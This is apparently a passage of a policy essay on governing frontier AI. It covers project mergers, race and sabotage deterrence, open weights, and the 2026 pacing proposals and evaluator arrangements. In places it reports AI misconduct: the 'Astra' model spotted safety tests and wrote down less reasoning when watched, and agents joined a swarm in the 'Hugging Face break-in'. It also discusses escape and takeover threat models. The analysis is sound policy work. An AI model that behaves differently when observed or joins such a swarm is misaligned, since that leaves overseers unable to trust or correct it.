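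The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. The larger the American lead, the more time the United States has to pause later, so speeding up now could allow more caution at the end. A merged project might extend that lead by pooling chips. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, the five largest American developers together used about 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone, although some of that serves customers. But a merged project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China could respond by merging its own projects, or try to slow the American one by blockading Taiwan, which is central to AI chip production. A government that had merged its companies to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause and use its lead for safety work.

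A merger could make theft harder because there would be fewer systems to secure and more government help. If a foreign intelligence agency has a 50% chance of stealing the best model from any one project, it has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once against three separate projects. Each of the three would have to cut its own risk to about 21% for them to be as safe together as one project. However, a single project would be a more valuable target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. It might also employ more people than the separate projects combined, giving spies more people to bribe or deceive. Hadshar and Davidson don't know which effect would be larger. They think a merger is more likely to keep models from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

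The clearest effect of a merger would be to concentrate power. It would remove the competitors best able to detect a secret loyalty in the project's models. The merged project would no longer have to sell its best models to keep up with rivals, so the public would probably get worse AI. The project would also work more closely with the government, partly because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. The company and the state would then be less able to check each other.

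Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain, and they think nobody should be very confident that merging would be good. They could be wrong if governments can't regulate separate companies, if only a single project can protect its models, or if China wouldn't speed up much in response. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. They have not modelled how that risk compares with the risk from power concentration.

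Whether a merger is worthwhile can depend on how likely an AI takeover is without it. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a merger would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but add three percentage points to the risk of an equally bad dictatorship. If the takeover risk is 5%, the merger removes one point of that risk and adds three points of dictatorship risk. If the takeover risk is 40%, the merger removes eight points and still adds three. The break-even point is 15%, so two people who agree on a merger's effects could still disagree about whether to merge if one puts the takeover risk above 15% and the other below it.

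Keeping several projects going may not be possible, since training costs are rising and automated research could put one developer far ahead. Hadshar and Davidson reply that an industry whose revenue is more than twice the cost of training has room for at least two developers. To stop the leader from pulling away, they suggest requiring it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also be required to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. Such rules would keep rivals in business but also close behind the leader, which is one of the conditions that lead developers to cut corners.

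### The case for a single project

More projects would mean more chances to build a dangerous AI, even if none of them hurried and all were equally careful. If each project has an independent 5% chance of producing an AI that escapes control, the chance of at least one escape is 5% with one project and about 23% with five. This danger is separate from the one in the 2013 race model, where extra teams usually add danger because they make each other reckless.

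A single project could also wait between attempts, studying each system, using the trustworthy ones for alignment research, and building a more capable one only when that research had caught up. A company with competitors can also wait, but it can't stop them from going ahead. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that private companies develop AI with minimal oversight and proposes seven safety features for a project under direct US government control.

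Extra projects also increase the chance that someone solves alignment. If each project has an independent 40% chance of finding a reliable method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92% with five projects. The others might then copy the method, or a regulator could require it. But a company might refuse to share a valuable discovery with its competitors. Developers also use similar techniques and might all fail in the same way, so both calculations exaggerate the effect of adding projects.

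The disagreement is therefore partly about whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain one that escaped. If they couldn't, and a single escaped AI could kill or blackmail most of humanity, there should be as few frontier projects as possible. If they could, having more projects would be less dangerous and might even help.

Another reason to merge projects is to control dangerous capabilities. If advanced AI made it cheap to design a pandemic, someone would have to stop terrorists from getting it, and a single project would have fewer models to guard and fewer customers to screen. Preventing others from building a similar system might require constant surveillance of data centres and the power to shut them down. Supporters of a single project can accept that some concentration of power is necessary and try to spread political control over that power, for example by having a legislature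 vote on the AI's goals.

That plan works only if the legislature stays in charge. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a single project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power, and say they have not seen a plan that comes close to solving this. The case for merging is therefore strongest if alignment is hard, one failure could be fatal, and the government running the project would still obey its own laws.

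### How a national project might provoke a race

The Manhattan Project is a popular model for a national AI effort. US energy secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. The United States built the atomic bomb in secret, but a modern AI project would need huge data centres that rivals could see from space.

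Katzke and Futerman argue that a country racing to superintelligence could avoid a serious risk of war in only three situations. Its rivals might not realise how important the technology was, but then there would be less reason to race them. The country might hide its progress, but its chips, electricity use and researchers would be hard to conceal. Or its rivals might hold off attacking because they thought they could still win the race, which would mean a close race with little time for safety. The comfortable lead that makes a single project attractive could therefore provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

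They also use a simple set of payoffs to show why trust matters. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so a country should hold back if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. An American project built openly to win could push China's estimate of *p* below that threshold. The threshold depends on the payoffs, which are invented. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, China would need to be more than 50% confident of American restraint.

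This argument applies to private companies too, since China could find five successful American companies as threatening as one national project. But a merger would make the government's intentions clearer and give rivals a more obvious target. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

A single project faces a moral objection even if no foreign country responds to it. If it gained enough power to take over the world, everyone else would depend on its goodwill, however kindly it behaved. People act decently partly because others can criticise them, refuse to work with them or vote them out. The project's leaders would be free of much of that pressure, and the job would attract people who wanted to escape it. Even well-meaning leaders might excuse abuses they believed necessary for safety.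 Two or three projects would reduce this danger but not remove it, since they could collude.

War on the Rocks compares the heads of frontier companies to the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, because both individually make decisions that could harm millions of people. A national AI project under the president's command could leave both kinds of decision to one person. Members of Congress have proposed requiring more than one person to approve the first use of nuclear weapons, and the same rule would make sense for the most dangerous uses of AI.

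Allies of the United States saw a small example of centralised control in June 2026. According to *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), the US government shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, then the leading frontier model, over domestic cybersecurity concerns. It used export controls because they were its strongest available tool, and it cut off allied countries without seriously considering the effect on them. Users could still turn to other companies' models, but if there had been only one project, the order would have cut them off from all frontier models.

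Leicht still thinks access deals and mutual dependence are the best hope for American allies. But he argues that if frontier AI is decisive and the United States stays as unpredictable as it is now, any reasonable country will conclude it needs its own frontier AI. So merging American projects could lead to more competitors abroad, although most countries would struggle to pay for a frontier project.

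### Sharing out a single project's power

Hadshar and Davidson suggest a compromise to get some of the benefits of both arrangements. A single project would do only pretraining and safety tests, and would have to share its models with several private companies. The companies would adapt the models, build products and compete for customers. The project itself could not sell products or use its profits to lobby politicians.

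This would end the Western race in pretraining, but the companies could still rush later stages. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was in reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, so the companies would need safety rules as well. Limiting the project's job also wouldn't restrict what its models could do. The staff would have the strongest AI before anyone else and would probably want to use it to automate their own research.

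If the project broke the rules, its customers would have a reason to complain and the money to do it. They would notice if it started charging monopoly prices or stopped delivering new models, but they might not notice if it secretly kept a better model for itself. They would also find it hard to leave, because nobody else would be allowed to train a replacement. Hadshar and Davidson point out that competing companies have to share their AI to survive, whereas this project would share its AI only because a policy required it to. Independent inspectors and a reserve of chips outside the project's control would make the policy harder to reverse.

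### A project run by several countries

A multinational project would put several governments in charge, so that if one became authoritarian, the others could object. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers this arrangement because, if progress was fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. It says a private company would probably have more difficulty becoming one, since its own government could seize it first. But it warns that a seizure might be hasty and leave other countries with no say.

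Forethought favours a coalition of democracies over a project open to every country, provided the danger of an accidental world government is taken seriously. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with only 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. It also argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people multiplies representation by 100 million, while including all eight billion people would multiply it by only another 80. The billions of people excluded would have good reason to dispute this use of ratios to measure representation.

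The voting rules would also have to keep working once advanced AI exists. If each person had one vote, a country might gain control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. If each country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought therefore proposes giving each country a fixed voting weight, although the weights would become less fair as populations changed. The first agreement would be temporary, like that of the satellite organisation Intelsat, so that members could renegotiate once they had better advice from AI.

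A member government's vote in a multinational project matters only if the project has to obey it. Members might keep some power by splitting the data centres between them and requiring several governments to approve each major training run. A temporary agreement also needs a way to remove the people in charge when it expires, since the AI could help them stay. Outside countries might restrain a single country's project by refusing to supply essential chipmaking equipment. A multinational project that included the whole supply chain would be harder to restrain this way, so it could have better internal checks and still be less constrained from outside.

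Excluded countries would need a share of the benefits and a promise that the project would respect their sovereignty. Forethought thinks they might otherwise steal the models, rush their own work or attack the project. But a project powerful enough to frighten them could also break its promise. Letting them inspect the data centres before the project became that powerful would reassure them more than a treaty signed afterwards.

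### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival countries might instead prevent each other from building a dominant project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, others would sabotage its project because they would be in danger whether it kept control of the AI or lost it. Wang now runs Meta's AI work, which gives him an interest in an approach that leaves several developers in business.

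The sabotage could escalate gradually. A country might begin by spying on researchers, then corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. If this didn't work, it could openly hack a data centre's cooling system and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Building a data centre underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and spies could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think countries are already in a situation like this, even without a treaty.

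"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that countries explain in advance what they would attack and how far they would go, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. It also proposes putting large data centres far from cities and letting AI systems inspect them without revealing company secrets. Rivals could then target the projects that threatened them and leave ordinary AI services alone.

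Deterrence depends on rivals who fear for their own survival, not on rules that a project can change itself. But those rivals have to know when a project has become too dangerous. If automated research sped up progress tenfold, a rate that Hendrycks and colleagues consider, a rival that took three months to notice would have missed two and a half years' worth of progress. A false alarm could lead to an attack on a harmless data centre, or to war.

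Deterrence also protects countries better than it protects citizens. China has a strong reason to sabotage an American project that could disarm it, but much less reason to stop an American president from using existing AI against American voters. MAIM might therefore prevent a world government and some of the most reckless racing, but courts, elections and independent officials would still have to prevent a domestic coup.

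### Control or distribution

Even with several frontier projects, the best AI could be available to very few people. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, contrasts two approaches in his July 2026 essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* Control means restricting access to the strongest models, while distribution means giving many people access and making governments and companies more transparent. Control helps against terrorists and escaped AI, while distribution helps against people who want to rule everyone else.

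Barak doesn't support either extreme, but he is especially worried about power concentration. He wants narrow restrictions for measurable risks and wide access otherwise. In one of his scenarios, an AI-assisted terrorist attack leads the US government to restrict all new models to national security and AI research. China responds with its own secret programme, and eventually one side attacks because it thinks its lead is temporary. Restrictions meant to make AI safer could therefore lead to a race that outsiders know little about. Barak's employer earns money from wide access, so he isn't a neutral judge, but this doesn't make the scenario less plausible.

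He also doubts that AI of good character could prevent a power grab. A model working in a classified facility may know too little about the outside world to recognise a coup, and he doesn't want AI to decide when to leak state secrets. He would rather give legislators, judges and journalists powerful AI to monitor the government. An AI monitor could read far more documents than a person, and officials could erase its memory afterwards to protect secrets. But it would need access to those documents, and a president planning a coup would have good reason to refuse.

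If many people had AI that served them faithfully, a dangerous AI might also face many others trying to detect and stop it. Barak argues that defenders could win many such contests if they had much more computing power than attackers and used it wisely. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on how AI could weaken people's economic power, makes a similar case but says it depends on how fast an AI could improve itself. If it could do so extremely fast, nobody else's AI would help much, so it would be best to build as few risky systems as possible. If it improved more slowly, a world where many people had capable AI would be harder to take over.

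The systems would also have to be independent enough not to fail together. Barak believes today's models usually misbehave in ways connected to the task they were given, so a monitor with a different task shouldn't join in. The Hugging Face break-in gives some reason to doubt this, because hundreds of agents joined in. But they had been working on similar tests, so the incident doesn't show that a separate monitor would have helped them. Monitors from several developers would be safer than copies of one model.

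Even perfectly obedient AI could be dangerous if some owners wanted to cause harm. Nuclear deterrence depends partly on there being only a few nuclear powers, most of which want to survive. It would be much less reliable if thousands of people could make similarly destructive weapons, since some might not care about surviving. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want countries to track AI chips, protect model weights and keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists, while still allowing several states to have advanced AI.

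Hendrycks and colleagues think cyberattackers have a strong advantage against critical infrastructure. Barak thinks AI will eventually help defenders more, because it makes finding bugs, installing updates and watching networks all day cheaper. Both could be right about different targets. A technology company can repair its software quickly, but a hospital or water company may use old programs that nobody there fully understands. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows that even good defenders need time to get their fixes to users.

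Barak is less sure about biological weapons. He sees limits on what models will say as a way to gain time for better defences, such as screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks early. The Intelligence Curse argues that such defences would also protect freedom, because people who have just survived a catastrophe are more likely to accept a government that takes control of AI. That is a convincing reason to build the defences, but not to release dangerous models before they work, because a release, unlike a restriction, can't be reversed.

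Barak objects to reserving powerful models for the government or for AI research, because he considers these the most sensitive uses. If developers trust a model to help with national security or train its successor, he thinks they should also be able to build safeguards good enough for public access. His argument counts against secrecy inside companies, where fewer people can notice a failure. But a model that is safe with vetted staff could still be dangerous in the hands of a terrorist, so wide access needs safeguards against dangerous users as well as evidence that the model itself behaves safely.

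### What open weights can and can't do

Open weights are the most permanent form of distribution, and downloaded copies would survive even a government order to shut down the original service. Journalists can use an open-weight model to examine documents they don't want to send to an AI company, and a small business can adapt it to local needs. The French company Mistral announced another open-weight model in October 2026. Marchandon reported in *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had criticised companies that keep the advantages of frontier AI to themselves.

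Open models also put pressure on the prices of closed ones. The Intelligence Curse gives the example of a system that can replace a skilled worker for $20,000 a year. An employer might pay that, but few workers could afford the same system to start their own business. A free model of similar quality would make it harder for a company to keep the price that high.

But people still need chips to run a model, and the best models keep getting larger. In *All Watched Over* (2026), Barak contrasts this with the personal computer, which spread power because machines became small and cheap. AI is cheap today partly because data centres handle many customers' requests at once. A person who runs the same model at home loses that saving. Renting chips avoids the cost of buying them, but it lets the cloud company cut off the service.

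Giving everyone the same model wouldn't give them equal power. Suppose each copy of a model needs eight H100 chips. A newspaper with eight chips could run one copy, while OpenAI could run more than 200,000 with the computing power that Epoch AI estimates it used at the end of 2025. The newspaper could investigate one company, while OpenAI could assign a copy to every large company in the world and still have most of its copies left for research. As long as more copies can do more work, publishing the weights gives most of the extra power to whoever owns the most chips.

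Users of an open-weight model also depend on its developer for the next one. If the developer stops publishing weights, they may be unable to train a successor themselves, and their model will fall behind. Groups are trying to train models on computers spread across many places, which could eventually reduce this dependence. For now, open weights protect people better against losing the AI they already have than against a company or government that gets much better AI.

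Wider access to computing power would help more with that problem. A legislature could reserve chips for courts, auditors and journalists, who could use them to run open models without asking an AI company or the president for permission. One percent of OpenAI's estimated computing power would be about 17,000 H100s, enough to run more than 2,000 copies of the model in the example. The law would have to protect the budget and the machines from the officials being watched. It could also give inspectors supervised access to the strongest closed models, so they could investigate without anyone having to publish every dangerous capability.

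## The 2026 proposals to slow development together

In 2026, people at the leading companies proposed that the companies all slow down at once rather than merge their projects. No company would have to give up its place to a rival. Critics answered that an agreement among the leading companies would itself concentrate power.

### From a staff letter to an outline for a law

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The signatories wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that society may need "the option to buy time". Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask anyone to use those tools yet. Peter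 Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement, but by the first evening only 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, according to a count quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*. SpaceXAI was notably absent. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea in company statements (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). On 3 September, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI also urged the companies to coordinate (New York State Assembly, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

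Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) went further and asked companies to start slowing down. One reason was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The other was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents might do. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he does not explain how he reached this forecast.

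His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. The second step could break competition law, so Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let rival developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

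Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Altman said OpenAI would also let evaluators in. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman's nor Musk's reply was a full endorsement.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This could make things worse, because a dangerous system could still emerge inside a company, which would also have AI that nobody else could use. To reduce both dangers, pacing has to cover what companies build and use internally.

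On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible federal law that would cover AI companies' internal work as well as their releases. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its successors, and pacing of the frontier more generally. According to a summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check for dangers such as loss of control. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block a model's training, internal use or release.

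### The case for slowing down together

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in support of the July statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown that a company can stop for a few weeks, but that may not be long enough to find out whether a model is safe.

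In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) reports that safety testers found that OpenAI's Astra model recognised about half of their tests as tests, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez argues that each week of delay gives rivals a chance to win over customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the release, but its August pause ended before anyone had established whether Astra was safe.

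If all the companies agreed to spend the same three months on extra tests, none would fall behind the others by being cautious. This works only if each company believes the others are really testing, which outside evaluators could check. Nolan reports that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to everyone.

The extra time also has to be useful. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers had little to study. Now they can study misbehaviour in real systems. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's model of three companies, more time for safety research also reduced the chance of catastrophe far more than larger safety budgets did.

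Fist and Khan are more cautious in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They identify three claims behind the July statement: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be seriously risky, and having the option to slow down is a good response. They are uncertain enough to want policies that would do little harm if the fears prove exaggerated, because slower progress could also delay cures for diseases. This favours building the tools for a slowdown now and deciding later whether to use them. But waiting too long would be a mistake, because evaluators need time to learn how a company works before they can tell whether it is keeping a promise.

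### How a waiting period would work

The most specific proposal in Part 2 is the speed limit. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), another hostile source, a company that trained a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from getting out of control.

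The comparison is a good one because the same wait slows progress proportionally more as research gets faster. Suppose each generation takes 120 days of work, which can't start until the previous model is allowed to help. A 90-day wait then stretches the cycle to 210 days, 1.75 times as long. If automation cuts the work to ten days, the same wait stretches the cycle to 100 days, ten times as long. However good the AI becomes, if each model builds the next, a 90-day wait allows only about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic's own trial rule of 14 days would allow up to 26.

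These figures count the whole wait as lost time, but a company could keep using its previous model for research, so progress would slow by less than this. Anthropic's rule also exempts safety work, which can be hard to separate from work that makes a model more capable. A company could cheat by labeling an experiment on better reasoning as alignment work, and only someone who could see the experiment would know.

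The wait would do less to stop a would-be dictator, who might use the new model to plan a coup or break into military systems rather than to build its successor. Limits on who may instruct the newest model would therefore still matter.

### The cartel charge

The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could view a pacing agreement as a cartel under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. In a cartel, competitors agree to limit what they produce so that they all earn more. An existing law on joint research offers only partial protection.

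According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI down. The plaintiffs rely on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Praising a competitor's essay is weak evidence of an agreement to limit output. But the suit shows why companies might be afraid to discuss details, even if they only want to discuss how long to test a model.

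The leaders could profit from a slowdown. They are spending enormous sums to stay level with each other, and if they all trained new models less often, they could spend less and earn money from each model for longer. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest for the newest abilities, which suggests how much competition costs the leaders. But companies outside the agreement would keep improving and eventually offer something just as good for less, so the leaders would need to slow them down too to protect their profits.

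This is why many critics worry more about the regulation than about the agreement. Il Foglio describes embedded evaluators as a way of raising rivals' costs, in which Anthropic accepts a burden and then asks the state to impose it on everyone else. The article uses the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists", which refers to two groups that supported bans on selling alcohol. Baptists did so for moral reasons, and bootleggers because they sold alcohol illegally. The article argues that Anthropic plays both parts. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that only large, established companies could easily afford heavy regulation, and that open-source models may be the greatest long-term threat to companies like Anthropic.

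Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies also questioned whether the waiver would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a broad exemption from antitrust liability, while PYMNTS says that Amodei asked for a narrow one. The difference matters because a waiver that let companies agree on how long to test a model, with officials present, would be much harder to abuse than one that also let them discuss prices or customers.

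*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes another structure for safety talks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the companies to police themselves without asking permission or forming a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker. His advice avoids the legal problem, but a company that slows down alone is still at a disadvantage.

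Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the opposite criticism, that the plan asks too little of the companies. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he doesn't think the industry should regulate itself, least of all under the company that is winning. In a newsletter about the article, he notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market debut.

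Amodei's financial interest is a good reason to examine his proposals closely, but it doesn't make them wrong. The antitrust objection applies mainly to agreements between companies, and Congress could impose a waiting period without letting competitors negotiate anything. The American Conservative quotes Amodei's view that regulating all US frontier companies is the most effective method, because it covers those unwilling to cooperate. He wants voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time to pass. A law would not answer the other two objections, the cost to newcomers and the power of the regulator.

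Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off, Freedom Bunker reports. US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so an agency that extended one company's wait by 90 days could decide who leads the industry. Outsiders might not be able to tell whether the agency had a sound safety reason or was helping a company that the president likes.

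### Who watches from inside

Much of the case for pacing depends on evaluators who can see what companies are doing. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic described its arrangements for them on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI described its own in mid-November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

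| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has access** | Six METR staff have employee-like access; other evaluators have less | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope |
| **Who may publish** | METR, and Anthropic can't veto its reports; other evaluators have more limited rights | All four may publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to delay |
| **Who may redact** | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

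The right to publish improves on ordinary testing, in which a company can keep quiet about a bad result. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have not fully provided employee-like access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

Redactions can also remove much of the evidence behind a finding. According to Freedom Bunker, METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI doing AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The public still learned about a speed-up that a company promising to slow down might have preferred to hide, but readers had to trust METR's account of how it reached its conclusions.

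Because METR works inside both companies, it could support an agreement on pace by telling each one whether the other was keeping its promises, without passing on secrets. But both companies would have to trust METR. The American Conservative points out that METR takes no money from AI companies but gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. These ties don't show that METR has gone easy on Anthropic, and its November findings suggest it hasn't, but a competitor would still have good reason to want a second opinion.

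Anthropic's own June 2026 policy proposal would address part of this problem. As The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains, developers covered by the rules would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. Under the voluntary arrangements of 2026, by contrast, each company made its own agreements with evaluators.

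Evaluators can report a broken promise, but they can't punish anyone for it. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them. Without penalties, a company that breaks an agreement risks damaging its reputation and perhaps losing some staff. That might deter cheating when rivals are evenly matched and the gain is small, but it probably wouldn't deter a company that thought it was a few months from automating its research.

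### Is regulation or dispersal a false choice?

Penalties make pacing more credible, but they also give more power to whoever imposes them. Amodei addressed this tension in August 2026, in a reply to the investor Gavin Baker. He argued that regulating AI is compatible with distributing power over it, because fair institutions can disperse power and rules can be written to bind only the leading developers.

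The second reason depends on where the law sets its thresholds. The June proposal exempts developers below certain thresholds, which at first depend mostly on computing power. Anthropic would review them at least once a year and eventually base them on what a model can do, because it expects dangerous models to need less and less computing power. If AI keeps getting cheaper at its recent rate, much smaller companies will soon be able to build models as capable as today's best, and a threshold fixed at today's level of danger would eventually cover them as well as the leaders. Raising the threshold as the frontier advances would keep those companies exempt, even if their models were dangerous.

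Whether a waiting period would protect the leader also depends on which models the law covers. Suppose one company finishes a model three months before its closest rival finishes an equally good one, and the wait is 90 days. If the law covers only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's trial rule does, the rival doesn't have to wait. Both companies can then start using their new models for research at about the same time, and the leader loses its lead. If the law covers every model above a fixed level, the rival has to wait too, and the leader stays ahead. The narrower law is very hard to describe as a cartel, but the broader one is safer because the rival's model could be just as misaligned.

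Compliance costs are less of a problem than critics suggest if the rules apply only to frontier developers. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, about 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The same service would take a fifth of a newcomer's budget if that budget were $1 billion a year. The newcomer would probably need far less, but regulators should base the requirements on how much risk a company creates rather than on what the leaders can afford.

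The details of Amodei's proposal give some support to his first reason, that fair institutions can disperse power, because they would keep one agency from holding all the power over AI. thezvi quotes him as saying that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. He also wants to keep existing liability law, so a company that obeyed the regulator could still lose in court if it had been careless. Evaluators would also have their own view of what was happening.

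Amodei seems to have become more willing over the year to let states regulate AI. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that federal law override state law only in a "surgical" way. States could still act on issues such as child safety, but not on the specific safety functions that the federal law covered. By November, Amodei wanted them to be free to go further in most areas. This change would disperse power more, though a company might have to follow several sets of rules.

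The power to block training is harder to reconcile with his reply. States and courts can add requirements or award damages after something goes wrong, but neither can easily restart a training run that a federal agency has stopped. The outline calls for a defined administrative process, which should at least force the agency to give reasons. Much would still depend on whether a judge could review the evidence quickly and whether the president could dismiss the agency's leaders. In 2026 the government had already cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and punished the company for limiting military use of its AI, so officials could plausibly use a safety law against a company they were in a dispute with.

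Amodei is right that regulation and the dispersal of power don't have to conflict. A waiting period for frontier-advancing models, equally long for every company, would slow the leaders and let others catch up. An agency with wide discretion over individual companies would be much more dangerous, even if Congress created it with good intentions.

### Washington's response

Trump rejected the September plan. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump repeated his usual line about the winner of the AI race and swore. According to Freedom Bunker, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, argued that Amodei had no business running Anthropic if he really believed frontier AI could end humanity.

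Two weeks later the White House accepted part of the plan. On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page accord on what the administration now calls "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing any problems.

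The accord can't be enforced, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or single testing method, so each company can interpret it differently. None of its four layers limits how fast a company may advance. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually become law. These meetings give competitors a forum for discussing safety, but an agreement on pace could still get them taken to court.

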